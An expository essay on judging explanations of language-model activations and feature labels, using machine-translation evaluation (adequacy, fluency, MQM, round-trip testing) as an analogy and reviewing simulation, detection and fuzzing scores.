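# Judging whether a learned explanation faithfully translates a network's internal representations

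## Explanations of activations as translations, and what makes one right

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it concerns large language models, which predict the next *token* of a text, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The model processes the text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is called an *activation*. Activations carry information the model has computed so far about a passage, but a person can't understand that information just by reading the numbers.

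Early attempts to interpret networks examined one neuron, or single unit of the network, at a time. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this ran into trouble because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers now look instead for *features*, which are directions or units in activation space that respond to some recurring property of the input. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The directions come without names, so a person or another language model looks at the passages where a feature responds most strongly and writes a *feature label*, such as "dog racing".

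A *verbalizer* is a language model that takes a whole activation as input and writes a paragraph about it, without using the dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built verbalizers for several of the Claude models made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained each verbalizer jointly with a second model that turns the paragraph back into a vector, and they describe the paragraphs as translations of the activations. Here, *explanation* means any text that someone offers as the meaning of a feature or an activation, whether a label or a paragraph.

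These explanations read well, but some of their claims are wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, one of Anthropic's verbalizers got the subject right but cited a chronicle that the passage never mentions. A translator would recognise this problem, and people who evaluate machine translation have spent decades working out how to measure it.

### Adequacy and fluency

*Adequacy* is how much of the source's meaning a translation conveys, without adding to it or changing it. *Fluency* is how well the translation reads, judged without the source. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of scoring the two separately to the 1966 ALPAC report, an early assessment of machine translation that used the terms "fidelity" and "intelligibility". Separate scoring became a working procedure in the early 1990s, when the US Advanced Research Projects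 Agency (ARPA) needed to compare the rival translation systems it was funding.

ARPA's evaluators began in 1992 by having a panel of professional translators grade machine translations as if a human colleague had produced them. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994) report in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* that the evaluators gave up this method because few experts could spare a week, those who came struggled to reach consensus, and the machines made so many errors of unfamiliar kinds that the organisers had to alter the grading scale.

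The replacement needed a bilingual person only at the start, when a professional translated each text into English. The organisers cut this reference translation into fragments of about a clause each. Readers who knew only English then looked for the meaning of each fragment in the machine's version and rated how much of it they found, from one (absent or almost incomprehensible) to five (complete). For fluency, the same readers rated how well each machine sentence read as English, also from one to five, without looking at the reference.

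The two scores could rank systems differently. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) reports the 1993 results on a scale from 0 to 1. On French texts, IBM's Candide, which relied on a statistical model of language, scored higher than the commercial system Systran on fluency (0.580 to 0.540) but lower on adequacy (0.670 to 0.743). The system with the better English conveyed less of the French meaning, a pattern that is familiar today, though the margins here are small and only eleven people judged.

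Later campaigns kept the two five-point scales, with adequacy running from "None" to "All" and fluency from "Incomprehensible" to "Flawless English", but nobody told the judges how to quantify meaning or how many grammatical errors separated one level from the next. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) found that judges' two scores were so closely correlated that the distinction between adequacy and fluency "might be false". WMT, the yearly evaluation campaign for translation systems, switched first to ranking and then, in 2017, to a single score centred on adequacy.

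Changing the judge's task made the distinction between accuracy and fluency usable again. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each error in the text and assign it a category and a severity, instead of grading the translation. Accuracy errors include *mistranslation*, *omission* (missing source content) and *addition* (information not in the source), while grammar and punctuation errors fall under fluency. A formula then converts the marks into a penalty. In the version that Freitag and colleagues settled on, a major error adds 5 points, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and any other minor error 1. A segment too garbled to annotate gets 25, the maximum penalty.

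When annotators sort errors by kind, a system's adequacy and fluency rankings can differ. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of translation systems using WMT's MQM annotations from 2023 and 2024. In 26 to 33 percent of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the system with the better adequacy score did not also have the better fluency score. Good machine translation also loses more points to accuracy errors than to fluency errors. The seven English-to-German systems that Freitag and colleagues studied lost between 1.40 and 2.23 points per segment to accuracy errors and between 0.56 and 0.76 to fluency errors. Annotators still separate errors this way. For *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), professional linguists marked faithfulness errors separately from errors of grammar and style.

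Fluent but inadequate translations are the dangerous ones because, unlike garbled ones, they give the reader no sign that anything is wrong, especially when the sentences around them are correct. Neural translation systems sometimes produce fluent sentences that have nothing to do with the source, particularly on material unlike their training data. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) argue from tests of 53 language models that fluent writing still doesn't guarantee that a model preserves meaning or judges grammar soundly. Their starkest evidence concerns grammar, though, since models that translate competently did little better than chance at spotting ungrammatical sentences.

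Verbalizers are language models too, and their fluency is also a poor guide to whether their explanations are right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that as training went on, the explanations became less well written but scored higher on tests of informativeness. The rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat.

### A worked example

The following passage and explanation are invented. A language model processes this text:

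> Six greyhounds left the traps for the last race of the evening. The favourite stumbled at the first bend and finished fourth.

A verbalizer receives the activation from one middle layer at the final token and produces this:

> A short sports report about dogs. It describes a whippet race in Leeds.

The fluency is perfect, at five out of five with no MQM penalty, but the adequacy is poor. "Dogs" is right but could be more specific. "Whippet" is a mistranslation of "greyhound"; "Leeds" is an addition, since the passage names no town; and leaving out the favourite's bad evening is an omission. If an annotator counts all three as major errors, at 5 points each, the penalty is 15 out of a possible 25. *Human Evaluation of English–Irish Transformer-Based NMT* (2024) instead used the weight of 10 that the MQM guidelines recommend for a major error, which would make the penalty 30.

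The choice of scheme matters more than the choice of weights. ARPA's readers took fragments of a correct translation and searched for each one in the output. This catches omissions, such as the greyhounds and the favourite, but misses additions such as Leeds, because they are not in any fragment. Invented detail is a central worry with explanations of activations, so a scheme with a category for additions suits them better.

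The verbalizer received only one vector, not the passage, and that vector may contain nothing about the favourite's stumble. It is therefore also odd that the annotator marked the explanation down for leaving out the favourite, since this assumes that the passage is the source text.

### Three things a claim can be true of

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) offers a way to resolve this. Let $\pi$ denote one *forward pass*, a single run of the network. It includes the weights, the input and the whole computation, which produces the activation $h$ partway through.

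A claim is true *of the input* if the text alone settles it. A claim is true *of the computation* if it holds of the run as a whole, including what the model does with $h$ afterwards. Write $A^{\text{proc}}(\pi)$ for the set of all such claims. Truth *of the activation* is the subtle case, and Denamganaï defines it by elimination:

$$A_h(h) = \bigcap \{A^{\text{proc}}(\pi') : \pi' \text{ produces } h\}$$

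The activation $h$ establishes a claim only if the claim holds for every run that would have produced the same vector. If a text about a race with six dogs and a text about a race with eight could both produce $h$, then $h$ does not determine how many dogs ran, even if the texts state the number plainly.

The greyhound example shows how the three can differ. Suppose the model was trained on many racing reports from Leeds, so the vector encodes a likely venue, but the later layers don't use it. Suppose also that the vector doesn't encode the number of runners, and the later layers get it from the activation at the word "six" instead.

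| Claim | The input | This activation | The computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runners are dogs | states it | encodes it | uses it |
| There are six runners | states it | does not encode it | uses it |
| The venue is Leeds | does not support it | encodes it as a guess | ignores it |

Under these assumptions, whether a claim is right depends on whether it is about the input or the activation. "The text describes a race in Leeds" is about the input, and is unsupported whatever the vector contains. "The model represents the venue as Leeds" is about the activation, and is true. Verbalizers tend to write claims about the input, but their users often want to know about the activation.

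Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The explanations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The text had not mentioned one, but the model ended its next line with "rabbit", so the explanations seem to reflect a plan to use that word. The explanations for the same prompt also quoted an introductory sentence that was not there, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet". Checking the explanations against the prompt would show that both claims are unsupported, although only the quoted sentence looks like a mistake.

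*Confabulation* here means a claim in an explanation that the input text contradicts or does not support. By this definition, Leeds is a confabulation even if the vector encodes it. Denamganaï uses the word for details that are untrue of the activation, which is closer to what we want to know but much harder to establish. A verbalizer is least necessary for claims about the input, since anyone who has the text can read it. As Denamganaï points out, the valuable claims for overseeing a model are those that can be determined from the activation but not from the text.

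### Translation as sameness of belief

MQM gives annotators a way to count errors once they know what the source means, but it does not define what it would take for a vector and a sentence to mean the same thing. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, proposed a definition for a closely related problem. They studied pairs of artificial agents that learn to play cooperative games by sending each other vectors, a private language called neuralese. Under their definition, two messages translate each other if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

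Formally, a listener in situation $x_b$ who receives the message $z$ holds a belief $\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$, a probability for each situation $x_a$ that the speaker might be in. The quality of $z'$ as a translation of $z$ is the average distance between the two beliefs, over the contexts in which the messages occur:

$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, X_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', X_b)\big)\right]$$

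$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they become more different. The best translation is the one with the smallest $q$.

Suppose, with invented numbers for the greyhound example, that a perfect reader of the vector assigns 80 percent probability to the text being about a greyhound race, 15 percent to a whippet race and 5 percent to a horse race. Someone told only "a report about racing dogs" might assign 60, 35 and 5 percent, a divergence of 0.10. Someone told "a whippet race in Leeds" might assign 5, 90 and 5 percent, a divergence of 1.95. The empty explanation "a text about racing" leaves its reader with equal probabilities for all three, a divergence of 0.49. So the criterion penalizes vagueness, which a test of truth alone would allow, and it penalizes confident error more. Deleting the second sentence of the invented explanation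 would improve it.

Andreas and colleagues reject a rival definition, on which a message means whatever it makes the listener do. In their example, one language has a word for each of three shapes, including the hexagon, and the other can express only "few sides" or "many sides". The listener has to pull a lever according to the shape's size, and "few" happens to be the only word that guarantees the right lever for the hexagon. A translator who cares about the lever will render "hexagon" as "few", and the listener will pull the right lever while falsely believing that the shape has few sides. This might be enough for two agents that only have to cooperate, but not for a person who wants to understand what the agent represents. Preserving beliefs rather than behaviour also sacrifices little performance. If the divergence is at most $D$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a rational listener loses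 at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in expected reward.

The method had modest success in practice. One test used a driving game with two cars that could not see each other. A simple stand-in for a human listener had to tell from a translated message which of two situations the sending agent was in. It was right 57 percent of the time with belief-based translations, 45 percent with translations chosen by how often the message and phrase occurred in the same situation, and 50 percent with random translations.

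### No one can read both languages

Andreas and colleagues could compute the belief that a vector ought to induce because their games were small. They knew how likely each situation was and could model which messages an agent would send in it, so they could apply Bayes' rule. For an activation in a large language model, the possible situations are all the texts that the model might have received. The perfect reader in the example above does not exist, and nobody can work out figures like the 80, 15 and 5 given there.

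The analogy with translation is weakest here because activations have no bilingual speakers, as Andreas and colleagues observed of neuralese. ARPA could let people who knew no French judge translations from French because a professional had first supplied a correct one. No professional can supply a reference translation for a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they generally lack ground truth for what an activation encodes. Denamganaï connects this gap to the open problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to find out what a model knows when nobody can check the answer independently. Denamganaï argues that any experiment that labels an account of an activation true or false has either solved that problem or assumed it away.

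The lack of human ratings may be the greater loss. Researchers validate automatic measures of translation quality against human ratings, and they can check those ratings against the judgments of more skilled people. Freitag and colleagues re-examined a set of English-to-German translations in which WMT's raters had placed one human translator's work last of ten, below every machine. Professional translators using MQM placed it third, behind only the two other human versions. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators found 90 percent of the errors that standard WMT annotators had marked, while the standard annotations covered only 21 percent of the errors that the skilled translators found. Bilingual annotators evidently miss many errors, but other bilingual people can find them. There are no expert readers of vectors who could show in the same way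 that a test of explanations is too lenient.

Researchers can still calibrate a test when they know in advance what an activation should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five evaluations of this kind, and their explanations improved on them over training. They add that a language model given the full input text would probably score well on all five. Such evaluations can therefore show that a verbalizer recovers what the text already reveals, but we can only extrapolate from them to claims that the text leaves open.

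## Round-trip testing in machine translation

Someone who cannot read a language can still test a translation into it by translating the result back and comparing it with the original. Anthropic's verbalizers can be tested the same way, because they come with a second model that turns each explanation back into a vector. Machine translation researchers have decades of experience with this test, and much of it has been discouraging.

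Call the source text $x$. A forward translator $F$ turns it into a translation $y$, and a back-translator $B$ turns $y$ into $x'$, a text in the original language. A similarity measure then compares the two texts that the tester can read:

$$s = \text{sim}(x, x'), \quad \text{where } y = F(x) \text{ and } x' = B(y)$$

Round-trip testing is attractive because nobody has to read $y$, but this is also its weakness. The score depends on $y$ only through $B$'s output, so if $B$ turns two different translations into the same $x'$, they get the same score, even if one is correct and the other is nonsense. A high score therefore shows that this particular back-translator could recover the source from $y$, but not that a speaker of the target language could.

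### Two misleading round trips

Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gives an example of each way the score can mislead. In one, the free online translator Babelfish turned the English idiom "tit for tat" into the Portuguese "melharuco para o tat". The first word is the name of a bird, and the last is English, copied unchanged. The phrase means nothing in Portuguese, but Babelfish translated it back into "tit for tat", a perfect match.

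The other example is an instruction from a web page, "Select this link to look at our home page." Babelfish's Italian version was quite acceptable, apart from a possible gender error. Translated back into English, it became "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page."

A simple measure of word overlap is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both texts. For the idiom this gives $2 \times 3 / (3 + 3) = 1$. The two versions of the instruction have nine and ten words and share five, which gives $2 \times 5 / (9 + 10) = 0.53$. The useless Portuguese translation therefore scores higher than the usable Italian one. A better measure might give the Italian a higher score, but no comparison of $x$ and $x'$ could reveal the error in the Portuguese, because the two texts are identical.

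Round-trip testing also misses the gender error, because English nouns have no grammatical gender and the mistake disappears in the translation back to English. Crone, Power and Weldon (2020) warn in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* that errors of punctuation and verb conjugation can disappear in the same way. The score mainly measures the adequacy of $y$ and is a poor measure of its fluency.

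### Early use and Somers's experiments

Histories of round-trip translation as a check on translations usually start with the psychologist Richard Brislin's *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970). People who worked on machine translation were more wary of the method. Somers cites a 1990 warning that its results were unreliable, and advice on an IBM website in 2001 that evaluators could not tell whether the forward or the back translation had caused an error. But the public liked the method, and hardly anyone had tested it.

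Somers ran two experiments. The first used four texts of about 100 sentences each, two from French tourist office websites and two from European Parliament proceedings. Five free online systems each translated all four texts and then translated their own output back, making 20 round trips. Somers scored the forward translations against human reference translations and the returned texts against the originals. If the round trip were a good test, the two sets of scores would correlate.

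Somers scored forward and round-trip translations with BLEU, a standard measure that counts the word sequences two texts share, and found almost no correlation between the two sets of scores (−0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). With an F-score, a different measure of word overlap, the correlation was 0.61, which Somers still considered "nowhere near useful". For two of the four texts, the system with the best forward translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip.

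The returned text often scored higher than the forward translation, and the gap was greatest where the forward translation was poor. Somers's explanation is that the systems translated word for word when they failed to analyse a sentence, and translating word for word tends to give back the original words. One sentence about a court acquitting a man was translated into broken German and came back beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us". It still contained about two thirds of the original words, which was enough for a BLEU score of 0.59.

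In the second experiment, Somers tested whether a round trip could at least show users how translatable a text was. He compared three hard texts with three easy ones (Goldilocks, Canadian weather forecasts and entries from a tourist phrasebook). The easy texts had better forward translations, but by BLEU all six did about equally well on the round trip. The correlation between forward and round-trip scores was −0.31 for BLEU and 0.59 for the F-score. Somers concluded that the method was good for "absolutely nothing", but added that human ratings might have given a different result, because both measures give credit for matching words whether or not the sentence makes sense.

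### Explaining the poor results

Aiken and Park (2010), in *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation*, used human ratings in a small test of the method. They used Google Translate to translate ten English passages into Korean and back, and to translate a human-made Korean version of each passage into English. One English speaker rated both results for comprehension. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.65, which Aiken and Park took as evidence that the quality of a round-trip translation predicts the quality of a one-way translation.

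The study is weak support for round-trip testing, though later papers cite it as partly rehabilitating the method. The correlation is barely above the 0.61 that Somers had dismissed. More importantly, the one-way translations ran from Korean into English, which is the return leg of the round trip. The study therefore does not show whether a good round trip predicts a good translation into Korean, which is what an English speaker would use the method to find out.

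Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, blamed the similarity measure. In one of their examples, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" came back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately." The meaning barely changed, but a sentence-level version of BLEU ranked this round trip 1,947th out of 1,997. Moon and colleagues replaced BLEU with measures that compare *embeddings*, vectors that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. One of these measures, BERTScore, ranked the same round trip 1,033rd.

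Across 22 English-to-German systems from the 2019 WMT campaign, switching from BLEU to BERTScore raised the system-level correlation between round-trip scores and human judgments from 0.80 to 0.95. With BERTScore, the correlation was only 0.34 for English to Russian and 0.07 for English to Chinese, and the average over eight languages was 0.65.

In *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2023) offered another explanation for the early failures, which they traced to copying in statistical translation systems, the predecessors of neural ones. Translating back is easy when a system has left source words untranslated. With neural systems, they found that the round trip did allow accurate evaluation without reference translations.

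Copying is a real problem, but it can't be the whole explanation. Aiken and Park describe the systems in Somers's study as rule-based rather than statistical, although their word-for-word fallback had a similar effect. Moon and colleagues tested both older and neural systems on three language pairs. With BLEU, which measures word overlap, the correlations with human judgment ran from 0.26 to 0.53 for the older systems and from −0.63 to 0.80 for the neural ones. With BERTScore, which compares meanings, they ran from 0.62 to 0.77 for the older systems and from 0.47 to 0.95 for the neural ones. Newer systems did not reliably make word overlap a better measure, whereas comparing meanings helped with both generations.

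### The revival in 2026

Round-trip testing has a new use in comparing large language models in languages such as Hausa or Quechua, which have few reference translations and may have no judge that knows the language better than the models do. After a round trip from English, the judge only has to compare two English texts. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) introduces Lost in Translation, a benchmark based on this idea. A model translates each of 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, returning to English at the end of each chain. A second language model marks the errors using the MQM categories.

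Their most striking result is a rank correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and ratings on LMArena, a site where users judge models' answers. They computed this from simpler trips through one language at a time, for six model variants: three models, each with and without extended reasoning. With six items, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's places in the two rankings. If two neighbours change places and everything else matches, the sum is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.94. So the two rankings differ by a single swap. Only 6 of the 720 possible orderings agree this well or better, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but six variants of three models are a narrow base. Skorobogat and colleagues themselves say that they present their correlations for "directional contrast". LMArena's users also rate answers in general, so the result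 ties round-trip scores to overall ability in a language and only indirectly to the accuracy of the translations in the middle.

Skorobogat and colleagues checked whether the old objections still applied by writing 60 difficult passages, full of idioms, ambiguous words and shifts of tone. Models ranked almost the same on these as on the main benchmark, with a correlation of 0.95. The ranking is therefore stable, but it could still be wrong, because both sets of scores come from round-trip testing, which can miss the same errors in each.

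The round-trip task in M-GATE, a benchmark by Burkert and colleagues, includes a check against people. A model translates 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages, then translates each result back in a separate request, without seeing the original. Three small language models score how much of the meaning was preserved, from 1 to 5. For nearly every sentence, they also receive a note on what must be preserved, so "raining heavily" can earn full marks when the original said "raining cats and dogs".

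Three professional linguists scored 300 of these round trips on the same scale. Their average score correlated with the judges' average at 0.78, and agreement was as good for low-resource languages as for high-resource ones. Like the judges, the linguists saw only the English text at the start and end of each trip. The study therefore validates $\text{sim}(x, x')$ as a measure of how alike two English texts are in meaning, but it does not show how often a good $x'$ comes from a bad $y$.

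Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that meaning can survive a round trip by luck, or because errors in the two directions cancel, and that they cannot tell which direction caused a loss. They left out sentences that no round trip could test fairly, such as puns that depend on English sounds and deliberately ambiguous sentences, since a translator usually has to settle on one reading.

### How round trips fail

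The known failures come from six mechanisms, most of which make a bad translation look good.

| Mechanism | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | $F$ leaves source words untranslated and $B$ passes them through | Too high |
| Cancelling errors | $B$ reverses a mistake that $F$ made | Too high |
| Repair | $B$ restores something that $F$ lost | Too high |
| Unassignable blame | $x'$ is wrong, and either $F$ or $B$ could be responsible | Low for an unknown reason |
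| Paraphrase | $x'$ has the right meaning in different words | Too low if the measure counts words |
| One model in both directions | $F$ and $B$ share the same misconceptions | Often too high, since shared errors cancel |

Better similarity measures have largely dealt with paraphrase. Copying continued after the statistical systems were replaced, but it is partly under control. Crone and colleagues found that a forward translator sometimes returned whole English sentences unchanged, mainly those made up of names and titles, and that these got perfect scores. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) describes the round-trip score as "trivially fooled" by copying and by output in the wrong language. Its remedy was to discard any round trip if an automatic language detector classified the intermediate text as being in the wrong language. This filter would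 probably still miss a single copied word, like the "tat" in the Portuguese idiom.

Repair is harder to detect because only a competent back-translator can do it. Moon and colleagues give the example of "Kim Jong Un" being shortened to "Kim" in translation and restored to "Kim Jong Un" in back-translation. They suspect such repair is why one of their strong back-translators was less useful for evaluation than a commercial system of similar quality. Skorobogat and colleagues argue that the problem has shrunk. When they inspected translations by hand, stronger models often kept awkward or overly literal phrasing when translating back into English, because they had been instructed to translate faithfully. This is reassuring about style, but it is less clear that the same instruction would stop a model from filling in a missing name that it could easily guess.

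Determining which leg of a round trip caused an error requires information from outside the round trip. For *SemMT* (2020), researchers checked 500 English–Chinese round trips by hand and identified the faulty leg for each of the 265 mistranslations. They then tried to automate this by comparing each leg with the output of two other translators, Bing and Youdao. Extra translators don't fully solve the problem, because they make mistakes too. In 2006, Menno van Zaanen and Simon Zwarts had used several systems to reduce the effect of any one system's errors, and still concluded that round trips could not measure translation quality.

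Errors are more likely to cancel out when the same model translates in both directions. Suppose a model mistakenly treats the Fijian word for "whippet" as the word for "greyhound". It will translate "greyhound" into the wrong Fijian word, then translate that word back as "greyhound" and get a perfect score. Burkert and colleagues start a fresh request for the return translation, which stops the model from copying the original out of its context but doesn't remove this kind of error. Training the two directions together could make the problem worse, because they could develop a code that works only between them.

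An independent back-translator avoids sharing the forward system's mistakes but adds errors of its own. Moon and colleagues measured the effect of these errors by scoring the same 22 English-to-German systems with back-translators of varying quality. When they used BERTScore, the correlation with human judgment fell from 0.95 for Google Translate to 0.79 for the weakest back-translator, a model whose training they had stopped early. When they used BLEU, it fell from 0.80 to 0.51.

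### Ranking systems and certifying sentences

Nearly all the good results above are for ranking whole systems. Somers had already accepted that we can't learn anything certain about one sentence from one round trip, and hoped only that the errors might average out over a longer text. With better similarity measures they often do, but single sentences remain difficult to judge.

On English-to-German data, Moon and colleagues reached 0.95 for systems but only 0.19 for single sentences. The two figures use different statistics, and judging single sentences is hard for every automatic measure: sentence-level BLEU, which uses a human reference translation, scored only 0.25. From German into English, however, the round-trip figure was slightly negative, at −0.09. Crone and colleagues compared round-trip scores with professional translators' ratings of 7,000 English-to-German sentences and found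 correlations between 0.05 and 0.11, depending on the measure. For English to Chinese, the correlation was 0.25. Some of the human ratings were odd, which may have lowered these correlations, but the correlations are well below those of the best metrics that compare the source and translation directly.

An invented example shows how the same test can work for systems and fail for sentences. Suppose system A translates 90 percent of sentences correctly and system B 70 percent. Suppose also that 95 percent of correct translations pass a round-trip test, and so do 40 percent of wrong ones. The pass rates are then

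$$\text{A: } 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.895 \qquad \text{B: } 0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.785$$

The test ranks the systems correctly. But 0.12 of B's 0.785 score comes from wrong translations, so about 15 percent of the sentences that pass are wrong, and the score doesn't identify which ones. Someone reading one explanation of one activation has the same problem as a user with one of B's sentences. An average over thousands of explanations can show that one verbalizer is better than another, but not whether any single explanation is accurate.

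Even the ranking depends on wrong translations passing about equally often for both systems. If B's errors were all copied words that always passed, its pass rate would be $0.665 + 0.3 = 0.965$, and the worse system would rank first. The difference in quality between systems must also be large enough to detect. When Moon and colleagues compared only the few best systems for each language pair, the correlations generally fell towards zero or below. The correlations for BLEU with reference translations also fell, though usually not as far.

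## Testing a feature's label by predicting when the feature is active

The usual test of a feature label is also a round trip. One language model turns a record of when the feature is active into a short label. A second model uses the label to predict when the feature will be active, and a formula compares the prediction with the record. Both are lists of numbers, so nobody has to decide whether two differently worded texts mean the same thing.

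### From examples to a label

The procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to single neurons. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model they are studying and record how strongly a neuron activates at each token. They give the passages with the strongest activations to another model, the *explainer*, which describes what the passages have in common. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as the explainer to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model.

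Others soon used the same procedure on features from sparse autoencoders. A single model can have millions of these features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave their explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. They reported a cost of $200 per million features.

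The label depends on which passages the explainer reads. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the passages where the feature is most active are concise and specific but don't cover its weaker activity. Labels based on passages from the whole range of activity cover more, but some are too broad to be useful. EleutherAI, the research group that developed this pipeline, illustrates the two errors with a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

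### Simulation scoring

In *simulation scoring*, the test that Bills and colleagues introduced, a language model called the simulator reads the label and a passage, and predicts how active the feature is at each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions $\hat{a}_t$ and the real values $a_t$, over all the tokens in all the test passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

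A bar marks an average.

This example uses five words from the greyhound passage, each treated as one token, and a hypothetical feature that responds to dog racing. All the numbers are invented.

| | Six | greyhounds | left | the | traps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | |
| Predicted from "dog racing" | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.95 |
| Predicted from "dog breeds" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
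| Predicted from "animals" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |

For "dog breeds", the real values average 2.4 and the predictions average 2. The numerator is 56 and the denominator is $\sqrt{51.2 \times 80} = 64$, so the score is $56/64 = 0.875$. Predicting 10 where the real value is 8 does not in itself lower the score, because correlation ignores the scale of the predictions.

"Animals" is a much worse label than "dog breeds", but it gets the same score because the only animal in the passage is a greyhound. If we add a second passage, "The cat slept all afternoon", where the feature is inactive throughout, a simulator working from "animals" would predict activity on "cat". Over the ten tokens, the score for "animals" falls to 0.55, while "dog breeds" stays at 0.88. The test can penalise the broad label only if the passages include another animal.

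Bills and colleagues tested each neuron's label on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five drawn at random. Most of the labels scored poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, more than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the label accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity.

### Detection and fuzzing

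Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator must produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed treating a label as a classifier instead, so a good label should let a reader tell passages where the feature is active from those where it is not. Two of their tests, *detection* and *fuzzing*, are now in common use.

| Test | What the judge reads | What the judge answers | Cost per 100,000 features |
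|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and a passage | How active the feature is at each token | $3,600 |
| Detection | The label and unmarked passages | Whether the feature is active anywhere in each passage | $588 |
| Fuzzing | The label and passages with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens fit the label | $676 |

The costs are for 100 passages per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The simulation cost is based on a shortcut that needs access to the judge's internal probabilities; without that access, the cost rises to $18,700.

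In fuzzing, the marks on an active passage show where the feature responded, as in "Six **greyhounds** left the **traps**", and the judge should accept them. On an inactive passage, the marks fall on arbitrary tokens, and the judge should reject them. A common score for both tests is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of active passages that the judge accepts and the share of inactive passages that it rejects. A judge that guesses at random scores 0.5 on average.

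A label can get full credit on detection if it identifies the right kind of passage but the wrong word in it, and it can do well on fuzzing if it names the right words but leaves out the necessary context. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests. They also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 labels fitted particular passages. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Fuzzing and detection thus agree with people about as well as simulation, which takes more compute. However, the ratings can miss that a label is too broad, because such a label can still fit every passage a rater sees.

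### High scores for wrong labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked whether OpenAI's highest-scoring neuron labels were as accurate as their scores suggested. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a simulation score of at least 0.8 and tested each label in two ways. First, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each into a sentence, to see whether the neuron responded. Then they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the label.

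Across the labels, *precision* (the share of text fitting the label that activates the neuron) averaged 0.64, and *recall* (the share of activating text that fits the label) averaged 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1, but this is weak evidence about how the two are related, because every label in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1. Still, the error rates are high for labels that the simulation test had placed in the top 0.6 percent.

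Huang and colleagues also show how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but a test set can reveal this only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that the test set includes such a passage is about 0.5 percent.

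Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this kind of example into a general check on scoring methods. They start with a label known to be right, recorded as a list of the inputs it fits. In the *missing labels test*, they delete a random half of the list to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the *extra labels test*, they double the list by adding random inputs to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound metric should score the damaged label lower in both cases. They ran the tests on neurons in vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

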